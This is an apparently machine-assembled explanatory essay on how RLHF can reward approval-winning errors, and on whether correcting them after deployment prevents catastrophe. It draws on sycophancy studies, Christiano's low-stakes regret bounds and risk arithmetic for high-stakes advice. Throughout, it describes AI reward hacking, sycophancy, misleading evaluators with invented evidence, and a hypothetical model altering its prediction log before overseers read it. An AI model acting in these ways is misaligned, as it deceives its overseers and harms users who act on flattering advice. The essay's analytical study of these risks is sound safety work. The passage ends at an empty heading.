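# High-stakes decisions where a single approval-gamed error is already catastrophic

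## Gaming human approval, and the argument that its errors can be corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to shape answers that no computer program can check. A known weakness is that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one, so a model trained on their ratings can drift towards wrong answers, although nobody intended this and the model has no plan to deceive. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this drift is. A common reassurance is that the resulting errors are local, people notice them, and developers then correct them.

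### How ratings become training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text (pre-training). They then usually train it to imitate a curated set of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). For arithmetic and computer programs, they can also reward the model whenever an automatic check confirms the result. No such check can settle which of two poems is better or which reply is kinder. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* presents human preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer to check against.

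RLHF then proceeds in three steps. First, people rate a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any new answer, because asking a real person every time would cost too much. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This last step selects whatever scores well, and the model need not plan for the score or understand it. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts an example from OpenAI in which a model trained to produce text with positive sentiment ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

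Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The first is real correctness, which careful experts with no time limit can establish. The second is the rating an ordinary person gives in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and training directly optimizes only this prediction. Hurried people take shortcuts and tend to approve answers that sound assertive, run long or agree with them. A reward model that predicts their ratings well will learn to favor the same answers.

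Wen and colleagues tested whether the gap matters under ordinary training. They used one model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. These were small models, and evaluators with several hours would have caught more errors, but many chatbot users don't have that much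 time.

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the cost of accuracy, is the best-measured form of approval gaming. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a single model different instructions and then had a user repeatedly press it towards wrong answers. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. In two further studies with about 400 participants in total, people discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions, and they found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. They rated the openly sycophantic versions no higher than the uninstructed model, so users seem to penalise disagreement rather than reward extra flattery.

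RLHF may get more blame for sycophancy than it deserves. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. A habit learned by imitating text is not strictly approval gaming, unless people chose the text because it pleased them. The result does not undermine the finding of Wen and colleagues, who compared each model before and after RLHF and measured how often a wrong output convinces its reader, rather than sycophancy.

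### Mistakes, gamed errors and deception

A model can make an ordinary mistake out of ignorance. For example, it might give the wrong year when asked when a village bridge opened, because its training text never mentioned the bridge. No rater preferred that year to the true one.

An approval-gamed error is a wrong output that training favoured because it wins more human approval than the right one. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a neural network that was supposed to grasp a ball, with human observers judging its success. It learned to hold the hand between the ball and the observers, so that it looked to them like a grasp. The network could learn this without any concept of an observer, because attempts that put the hand in the right line of sight scored well and training reinforced them.

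To plan a deception, a system must also have some grasp of what its overseers believe and act in order to make them believe something false. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical future model called Alex that understands its own training and the psychology of its raters, and knowingly goes against their wishes when that is to its advantage. In a simple example from her *Appendices* to the essay, Alex gets into the log of its own predictions and corrects the bad ones before the evaluators read it.

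One participant in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* worries that raters who punish the misrepresentations they catch, and reward those they miss, will gradually turn accidental misrepresentation into something much more like skilled deceit. But the argument that errors can be corrected is meant for cases where this has not happened, and it deserves to be considered for those cases.

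### The correctability objection

The correctability objection grants that approval-gamed errors occur and denies that they lead to catastrophe. Its strongest version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind selection has no aim beyond the score of each answer, so the errors it produces serve no common purpose. They lie scattered over many subjects and users.
2. Scattered errors show up. Somebody acts on the wrong answer and the program crashes, or an expert reads it and objects, and no system is at work to conceal the pattern.
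3. Developers can train away or patch what has shown up, and the model has no motive to resist the repair.
4. Errors of this kind therefore do not add up to a catastrophe.

Much of the force of the argument that these errors can be corrected comes from the contrast with deception. A deceptive model could behave well during testing and badly afterwards, but a model that flatters because flattery scored well will flatter the tester too, and a tester who knows the right answer can spot the flattery.

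The best-known statement of the opposite view is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano helped to develop RLHF and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. The first part of the essay observes that trial and error works very well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for the rest. Experiments can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but they won't by themselves help Bob work out whether he should. Society will therefore pursue measurable stand-ins, such as reported crime in place of actual crime, and AI will pursue them so effectively that the results diverge from what people wanted. Christiano accepts much of the argument that errors can be corrected, since he expects that for a while people will see the problems, improve the measures and add restrictions. Later the system becomes too complex for people to understand well enough to keep fixing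 it, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The essay's second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a different danger that is closer to planned deception.

In the reply *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the pseudonymous writer grue_slinky argues that people try a new method everywhere, soon notice where it gives absurd results, and stop using it there, rarely with large-scale harm along the way. The example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s, a fast way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. With vinegar excluded, the next called for 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds Dantzig went back to common sense.

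Commenting under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. But if people had already lost the power to reverse things, he thought the loss would be nearly total. Christiano's median expectation in the same exchange was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

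The idea that developers can find and remove such errors has some practical support. Cotra describes a routine in which researchers notice a bad behaviour, guess at its cause, add training examples that tempt the model into the behaviour and penalise it for giving in, then test the retrained model on new temptations. She expects this to eliminate any bad behaviour that humans can understand and test for. Most of her pessimism rests on Alex's ability to plan, so her account comes close to supporting the objection for a model that cannot plan. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a way to search for errors before anyone trains a chatbot on the reward model. A language model proposes faults that the reward model might favour, the method measures whether it does favour them, and the results guide the next round of proposals.

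### Where the premises are weakest

The errors may not be scattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters err in regular and predictable ways, so a model that faithfully learns their ratings also learns their errors. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses the passage where he makes this argument. Cotra's *Appendices* consider the hope that individual biases would cancel out across a wide mix of raters. They might to some extent, but flattery works on nearly everyone. Errors can therefore lean the same way even when no shared aim produces them, which is less than the first premise needs.

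A sceptic in the dialogue reasonably asks why a reward model that is wrong in some places should be lethal, when people would lose value only in those places. The other participant answers that an approximate reward would do no harm if it were approximately right everywhere, but that in many regions human ratings are very far from what people want. The sceptic is not wholly persuaded and suggests that enough examples might rule out every error that matters. Neither has an experiment that would settle the question.

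The premise that errors show up has a more specific problem, since this training rewards a model for errors that look right. Wentworth's essay compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers for every drop in the error messages on a dashboard. Some bugs get fixed, but others only stop producing messages, so nobody knows to work on them. A commenter objected that this treats the matter as all or nothing, when RLHF plainly fixes some problems while hiding others and could still improve safety on balance. That seems fair. How much goes unseen is an empirical question, and one result from Wen and colleagues is discouraging. They tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

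Daniel Filan, interviewing Christiano for the podcast AXRP, objected that AI would surely misbehave moderately before it did anything world-ending, and that people would respond. Christiano replied that if a model fools its evaluators for a week, they can wait a month before judging it, and that this fixes every failure anyone has seen. The failures that remain are slower or more elaborate than any on record, so a long run of successful fixes is little evidence about them. Christiano also doubted that people could tell, at the time, which fixes were "band-aids" and which addressed the cause.

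### Errors too costly to learn from

Nearly all of this dispute is about whether errors build up faster than people find and repair them. Whether people can catch a single catastrophic error in time is a separate question. The vinegar in Dantzig's menu was harmless because Dantzig read the menu before eating from it, and could throw it away and run the program again. Wentworth notes that organisations hide problems all the time, and that the public often learns of them only through a disaster. Wentworth attributes humanity's survival to the difficulty of wiping out the species with twentieth-century means. If so, limits on the possible damage explain part of the success that the objection credits to noticing and repairing errors. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* also treats "low stakes" decisions as a special case.

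The objection that errors can be corrected may assume that no single error is too harmful. Its premises describe how people find and remove a fault after it appears, but they set no limit on the harm the fault may do the first time. Four settings test this.

- In nuclear command support, software would summarise warnings and options for leaders who may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is under way.
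- In pandemic response, officials act on forecasts while infections multiply, and cannot go back to the week in which a different measure would have worked.
- In the control of infrastructure such as power grids, one wrong command can set off failures that spread faster than operators can follow.
- In a medical, personal or political crisis, someone under great strain asks for advice and may act on it before anyone else has seen the answer.

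## How the argument depends on a limit to the harm of one error

The correctability objection ends with the claim that approval-gamed errors do not add up to a catastrophe. To check this claim, suppose a fault can produce at most M errors before developers have a working repair, and each error can cause a loss of at most L. The total harm from the fault is then at most M × L.

Suppose a chatbot has learned to please people who ask about tax by approving deductions that the law does not allow. Each wrong answer costs somebody at most 2,000 dollars, and the developer fixes the fault after at most 50 wrong answers, so the total loss is at most 100,000 dollars. The developer could compensate everyone affected and keep the chatbot in use. The premises of the objection all help to keep M low, but none of them affects L.

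Suppose the owner of a business worth 10 million dollars asks a similar chatbot whether to guarantee a partner's debts of 12 million, and it approves because owners like to hear yes. L now exceeds the value of the whole business. Excellent engineers might reduce M from 50 to 1, but even one error is too many. Correcting errors found in use cannot reduce M below 1, because someone has to notice an error before the repair can start. Testing might reveal the fault before any owner asks, which would make M zero, but that is a different reassurance from the promise to correct errors as they appear.

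M × L covers a single fault, and a model may have many. Two hundred faults like the one about tax could together cost 20 million dollars. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that developers can usually patch a failure they have identified, and that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in its objective, have done little damage. They worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers could make an objective that scores outcomes safe for a highly capable system only by supplying an impractical amount of information. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome may also turn out to be unattainable, so designers would have to describe millions or billions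 of alternatives. The theorems apply to an objective fixed in advance, whereas the correctability objection relies on developers who keep changing the objective as errors appear. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such changes would avert catastrophe.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) states the limit on harm more carefully. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters then is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

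His formal version describes an AI system that receives a sequence of T inputs and gives one output for each. U[t](y) is the expected utility, or probability-weighted value of the outcomes, if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves as people would want (is "aligned") at every later step. ρ (rho) bounds the difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two possible outputs y and y′. One choice can therefore lower expected utility by at most ρ if the system is aligned at every later step.

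Because of the assumption about later steps, ρ measures lasting damage. A mistake lowers U by the whole loss if nothing can undo it, but barely lowers U if a good decision tomorrow can.

The latency k is the delay before new data can affect the system's behaviour. Developers can train on everything up to step t before the system decides at step t + k. A newly exposed fault can therefore keep doing harm for about k decisions, and the harm it does in that time is at most ρk. In the counting argument, L corresponds to ρ. M is related to k but may be larger, since one round of retraining may not fix the fault.

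Christiano's goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve over T decisions. This means that the gap, which learning theorists call regret, grows no faster than a fixed multiple of ρk√T. If that multiple is 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, the gap is at most 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and at most 10,000 after a million. The limit on the average loss per decision therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

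Christiano argues for this goal by splitting the total loss into single decisions. For example, aligned behaviour throughout might be worth 100. A bad first decision lowers the expected value to 98, even if all later behaviour is aligned. A good second decision leaves it at 98, and a bad third lowers it to 97. The regret is 3, the sum of the two drops, so training that makes each drop smaller also reduces the total. The √T comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system learns while making decisions that count. The theory covers stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate dips above the lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar result for them, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed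 otherwise.

Retraining also makes distribution shift tolerable, where a model in use receives inputs unlike those in its training data and may handle them badly. In a low-stakes setting, developers do not have to foresee the difficult cases. They can let the system encounter them and then train it on the results. The system performs poorly until it adapts, but the total harm during that period is small because each bad decision does at most ρ harm.

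The argument assumes a perfect objective, because Christiano wanted to separate finding a good objective from making a system follow it reliably. But an approval-gamed error arises because the objective is wrong. Retraining on more ratings does not remove an error that raters like, and may strengthen it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound that allows for this, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after training has succeeded. The extra term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss no longer shrinks towards zero and may settle near ρε′. With k = 50 and ε′ = 0.01, and again ignoring constant factors, the extra term overtakes the first after 25 million decisions. People might accept this continuing loss in return for a useful system if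 ρ is small, but if ρ is large, longer use only adds to the danger.

Christiano thinks a situation can be dangerous even when the stakes are low. He imagines a world where safeguards force any big change to infrastructure or government to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still deteriorate piece by piece if people could not understand what AI systems were doing. He proposes dividing the alignment problem into two halves, low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and starts with low stakes partly because he knows how to define them and does not quite know how to define the rest.

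Some cases are hard to place in this division. In notes on Christiano's scheme, the blogger awestover supposes that a catastrophe has 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone, and is unsure whether this counts as low stakes. Under Christiano's definition, it seems not to. After 99 of the conditions are in place, an aligned system could still decline to supply the last, so nearly all of the loss falls on the decision that supplies it. ρ is therefore large, although the first 99 decisions looked harmless.

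### Small compared with what

Every real harm is finite, so some value of ρ always exists. Christiano notes that his bound is meaningful only when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. If one error can destroy everything at stake, the bound is trivial because it allows a total loss.

Whether ρk is small depends on who bears the loss. The 50 wrong answers about tax cost at most 100,000 dollars in total, which a large company would hardly notice. If they went to 50 separate customers, each would lose up to 2,000 dollars. If they all went to one family with savings of 60,000 dollars, the family could have nothing left after the thirtieth.

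The same holds for harm that money cannot repair. A chatbot that agrees with a patient's wish to stop taking a necessary medicine can cause the patient's death, which is a total loss for the patient but one death among many for the country. Doctors can warn other patients the next day. The destruction of a city would be a catastrophe for its country, but most of what humanity has at stake would survive. A defender of correction who is thinking of humanity and a critic who is thinking of the patient can therefore both be right about these cases.

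Writers on the subject consider harm at different scales. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and the crash of a robotic vehicle. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* is about AI systems that could take over the world, and recommends ensuring that no single system is ever in a position to kill all humans. That would limit ρ for humanity as a whole, but it would not protect a patient from a serious medical error.

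### Who states the condition

Christiano includes the limit on harm in his definition. Buhl and colleagues, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, make it one of four claims that a developer would have to defend. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers train it by having AI systems debate each other's answers before a judge, keep training it during use, and regularly reset the data centre.

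Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the system could not take that many before the next reset. Their argument treats every error as the worst one possible, but it still needs Z to be large. They acknowledge that in a high-stakes setting, the claim that errors can be tolerated fails by definition. The claim that the error rate will stay steady also fails, because developers can no longer rely on retraining during use. They also think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes.

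Other defenders of correction state part of the condition. grue_slinky remarked that large-scale harm is rare along the way. This is a claim about L based on past experience, and it is reliable only to the extent that future uses resemble past ones. Shulman made an explicit exception for cases where people have already lost the power to reverse what has happened.

OpenAI's policy relies on correction. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents safety as a science in which researchers learn from iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) describes this as releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and then refining the safety measures. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which the company explains that it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump. The company now sees a series of increasingly useful systems,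 and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Gradual progress makes the current system a better guide to the next, but it does not by itself limit the harm of one error, because ρ depends on what people use a model for as well as on what it can do. A model only slightly better than its predecessor might be the first that a hospital or a government trusts with an urgent decision, and ρ would then jump even though capability had barely changed.

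OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which correction worked. Staff with limited access to a model that could work on a task for a long time saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. That conclusion seems fair for such a setting, because limited internal use restricted the damage any failure could do and the number of failures that could occur before the pause. The company had therefore kept both ρ and k fairly small.

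### Adding losses and multiplying chances of survival

M × L and Christiano's bound both add up losses. Addition suits money, because a later profit can make up for an earlier loss, but it doesn't suit survival, because a person or a country has to survive every decision.

Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the payoffs of decisions instead of adding them. In their model, the payoff of each decision is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product is the chance that all the decisions avoid catastrophe. The decisions need not be independent, because each chance already takes the earlier decisions as given.

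Suppose each decision carries a 0.001 risk of catastrophe. The average payoff looks excellent at 0.999, but the chance of surviving 1,000 such decisions is about 37% (0.999^1000). If engineers cut the risk to 0.0001 and people respond by using the system for 100,000 decisions, average performance improves but the chance of survival falls to about 1 in 22,000. A 99% chance of surviving even the original 1,000 decisions would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 on each.

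Correction can change these figures greatly. If the risk per decision starts at 0.001 and repairs halve it after every 100 decisions, the chance of survival is about 82%, however long the system is used. But the repairs have to come from errors that did no lasting harm, because a repair made after a catastrophe protects only the people who are left to use the system.

Learning theorists often ask for sublinear regret, meaning that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss approaches zero. Christiano's √T is an example. Plaut and colleagues point out that this standard assumes catastrophe cannot happen, since it allows arbitrarily many harmful mistakes as long as the average keeps falling. They instead require the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, and their theorems concern when a learner that can ask a human for help can achieve this.

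A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lists the ways theorists usually avoid the difficulty. Some reset the learner at intervals. Others assume that it can always return to any situation it has left. A less obvious method is to judge the learner only by how well it does from wherever its past mistakes have put it. By that measure, a learner that has reached a state where every option is equally bad performs perfectly from then on.

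Christiano's definition avoids this flaw because it compares the result with what aligned decisions from the start would have achieved. It counts the full harm of a single irreversible error, so his bound is informative only where ρk is small.

### Limited harm, visible errors and enough time

The correctability objection works only if one error does limited harm, people can see the errors, and developers have enough time to make repairs before the errors accumulate. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

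The business owner who guaranteed the partner's debts sees the error as soon as the creditors call, and the developer may have a fix ready that afternoon. The case lacks only the limit on harm that the argument depends on.

Leaded petrol, which *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* uses as a historical case of trial and error going wrong, shows what happens when people cannot see the harm. Engines ran more smoothly on it, so drivers had good reason to approve. No single tankful did much damage, and refiners could have changed the recipe at any point. But revealing the problem required a large-scale test lasting decades, which public use of the petrol eventually provided.

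Small, obvious errors can also add up to a large loss before developers can fix them. Suppose developers notice a fault within an hour and need a day to repair it. If the model gives a million wrong answers that day, and each can cost up to 2,000 dollars, the loss could reach 2 billion dollars. Christiano measures latency in number of decisions, so a model with very many users can have a long latency even when its engineers work fast.

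All three can fail in a single case. Wentworth's essay imagines someone who asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works as promised, and the delighted owner publishes it. The owner never thought to ask whether others could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and they can. That one answer does enormous harm, nobody notices the problem at first, and by the time someone does, it is too late to withdraw the design.

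If a model has no plan to deceive, its errors are easier to notice and there is more time to correct them, but this has little to do with how much harm one error can cause. That depends mostly on who receives the answer and what they can do with it.

Marklund and colleagues trace catastrophe to extraordinary competence. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe. An untrained robot just falls over, and doing anything worse would take great skill. This is plausible for a system that would have to gain power before it could do great harm. But an adviser doesn't have to gain power if the person asking already has it. If a commander asks whether to fire, or a patient asks whether to stop a medicine, an ordinary mistake in the answer can lead them to do irreversible harm.

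Buhl and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility. Human judges may make fewer errors where the consequences are more severe, so that the mistakes that remain after training are mostly unimportant. That would limit the harm in practice, even if there is no limit in principle. But the judges would have to recognise which answers are dangerous. They might do this when the danger is visible in the answer itself, such as a fatal dose, but they would find it much harder when the same reassuring sentence is harmless to one reader and disastrous to another.

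### The path from one gamed answer to a catastrophe

A large possible loss does not make a catastrophe likely. A single gamed error can cause a catastrophe only if a critical case arises, in which a wrong decision would do catastrophic and irreversible harm, and the system gives gamed advice in that case. Even then, the harm occurs only if someone acts on the advice and nothing else, such as a colleague's objection or an automatic cut-off, prevents it.

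As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 critical cases arise. In each, the chance of gamed advice is 0.1, the chance that someone acts on it is 0.2, and the chance that nothing else then prevents a catastrophe is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe in each case is the product of these, 0.002, or 1 in 500. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the 20 cases is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.

The objection's claim that errors are local, meaning scattered, unplanned and easy to repair, affects these factors differently.

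| Factor | Invented value | Effect of errors being local |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases that arise | 20 | None. Events, and people's choice of where to use the system, determine the number. |
| The advice is gamed | 0.1 | Lower, if repairs made after harmless errors also work in critical cases. |
| Someone acts on it | 0.2 | None. Gamed advice may even be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake. |
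| Nothing else stops the result | 0.1 | Lower than for a deceptive system, because nothing is trying to defeat the safeguards. Otherwise unchanged. |

The multiplication is correct only if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The rate at which people follow advice in general is therefore the wrong figure to use for gamed advice, which training has selected for its appeal. If the chance that someone acts on the advice rose in the same proportion as acceptance of wrong answers did in Wen and colleagues' question task, it would rise from 0.2 to about 0.32, and the total risk would rise from 4% to about 6%.

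The safeguards may also share the weakness, even if no part of the system plans anything. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general point that several layers of protection work well together only if their failures are sufficiently uncorrelated. Suppose the last safeguard is a human reviewer who finds the same answers appealing as the raters did, so that gamed advice gets past the reviewer half the time instead of a tenth of the time. If the other figures keep their original values, the total risk is about 18%.

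The same numbers can be used to estimate how much correction reduces the risk. If developers recognise the first gamed answer in any critical case, whether or not it does harm, and remove the fault completely before the next case, there can be only one gamed answer. The chance that one appears in the 20 cases is about 88%, and it has a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1) of causing the catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1.8%, less than half the risk without correction.

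The benefit of correction grows with time. Over 200 critical cases, the risk would be about 33% without correction and 2% with it. But even perfect correction can't bring the risk below 2%, because it doesn't change the chance that the first gamed answer causes the catastrophe. In Christiano's terms, each gamed answer lowers expected utility by 2% of whatever the catastrophe would destroy. To reduce the risk further, developers would have to prevent the first gamed answer, or the people who receive it would have to become less likely to act on it without an independent check.

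## How selection for approval produces errors, whatever is at stake

The risk calculation above used an invented figure of 0.1 for the chance of gamed advice in a critical case. The real chance depends on how training changes a model's answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief.

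### How training reweights answers

They start from a base model, the model as it stands before preference training. Given a prompt x, it produces each possible answer y with probability π_base(y|x), and a reward r(x,y) scores each answer. Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones. A number β sets how much the reward counts against the distance moved, so a larger β means more pressure. The best solution has a known form:

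π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(βr(x,y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Suppose a forager tells a chatbot that the mushrooms in a basket are edible paddy straw mushrooms, but they are death caps, which look similar and can kill. The base model agrees with the forager in 20% of its answers and corrects the mistake in the other 80%. Every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β = 2. Each agreeing answer then has a weight of exp(2 × 0.5), about 2.72, relative to a correction. The share of agreeing answers becomes (0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%, so training has doubled the rate of a potentially fatal answer. With β = 4, the rate would be 65%.

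The central theorem applies to any behaviour that an observer can score in an answer. Training changes the average score by the score's covariance with exp(βr) among the base model's answers, divided by Z. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to have larger weights. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.275, and dividing it by 1.34 gives the rise of about 20 percentage points.

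Under weak pressure, agreement grows if agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than corrections do. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose 20% of answers agree before training. Every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, gets 3. Agreement falls to 17% with β = 0.5 but rises to 58% with β = 2. A developer who tested only the model trained with β = 0.5 would think that training had helped.

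Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for systems that write several answers and show the user only the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a 20% chance of agreeing with the user, and agreeing answers always outscore corrections, a system that writes four answers will show an agreeing one 59% of the time.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In this model, raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time when its reward is 0.5 higher. So a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to double the forager's risk.

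Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the average gap has the same sign as the raters' average preference for agreement, measured in log-odds. Log-odds weight lopsided results heavily, so agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the rest win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. Yet training with β = 1 would raise the agreeing share from 20% to about 25%, because it would nearly eliminate the few agreeing answers that raters almost always reject and make the others more common.

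Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also favour it because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that this second cause is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

Whether people prefer agreement in general is less clear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for greater sycophancy among 1,500 participants. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined people's past choices between answers in three datasets used to study or train chatbots. Most often,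 the preferred answer was exactly as agreeable as the alternative. When the two differed, people more often preferred the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on trivia and other factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. The average reward was higher for the agreeing answers on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a separate model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common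 on the questions where it earned a higher reward and less common on the rest.

The second result is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30–40% share is less certain, because the instructions to agree may also have made the answers warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone. On most questions, the truthful answer still received the higher reward. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy they measured predated preference training. An exponential weight can only amplify behaviour the base model already has.

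### No term for the cost of being wrong

If the base model agrees equally often and the reward gap is the same, the formula gives the same result for the mushrooms as for the question about muscle. Yet a mistake about the mushrooms may kill someone, while the other leaves a person with a wrong idea about exercise. The formula contains the probability of an answer, its reward and the pressure of training, none of which measures the harm a wrong answer would cause. Harm can affect the result only through the reward, if raters took it into account and the reward model learned to do the same.

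In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) compares two ways to account for some errors being worse than others. Developers can weight the errors during training, or they can train a system to report accurate probabilities and let the user weight the errors afterwards. If eating a death cap is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good mushroom, the forager should throw the mushroom away whenever the chance of poison exceeds 1 in 1,000. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, weighting errors afterwards is at least as good for every possible decision, because doing so during training tends to blur the probabilities. Training for approval could blur them too. If a chatbot replies "almost certainly fine" both when the chance of poison is 2% and when it is one in a million, the forager can't recover the difference by applying a rule later. Gans also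 allows that weighting errors during training may work better for people who find it hard to apply such a rule themselves, which could well include someone in a crisis.

Even without a term for harm, training may not lead a model to flatter people on grave questions, because raters may be more careful when an answer could hurt someone. If they prefer the correction about mushrooms strongly enough to change the gap from 0.5 to −0.5, the same training reduces agreement from 20% to about 8%.

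Shapira and colleagues note that the shift nearly disappears when the base model is confident regardless of what the user believes. If the base model knows the facts well enough to agree with the forager only 1% of the time, training with the original gap raises this to 2.7%. The odds of agreement still grow by a factor of 2.72, as they did when the base rate was 20%. Such a small change matters little for trivia, but in a critical case it means that the chance of a fatal answer has risen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 37.

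No one has rated a model's answers during a real decision to launch nuclear weapons, so a reward model can only extrapolate from prompts that people did rate. The extrapolation might favour caution or agreement. It is therefore an empirical question whether a habit learned on everyday questions carries over to grave ones.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for every agreeing answer. In the forager's case, the penalty is 0.5, the size of the gap. Agreement then stays at 20%, because the correction only preserves the base model's rate. To apply it, developers must be able to detect agreement reliably and know during training that the user is wrong, which is possible for mushrooms but not for a belief whose truth will emerge only after a decision.

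### Whether the pressure carries over to grave questions

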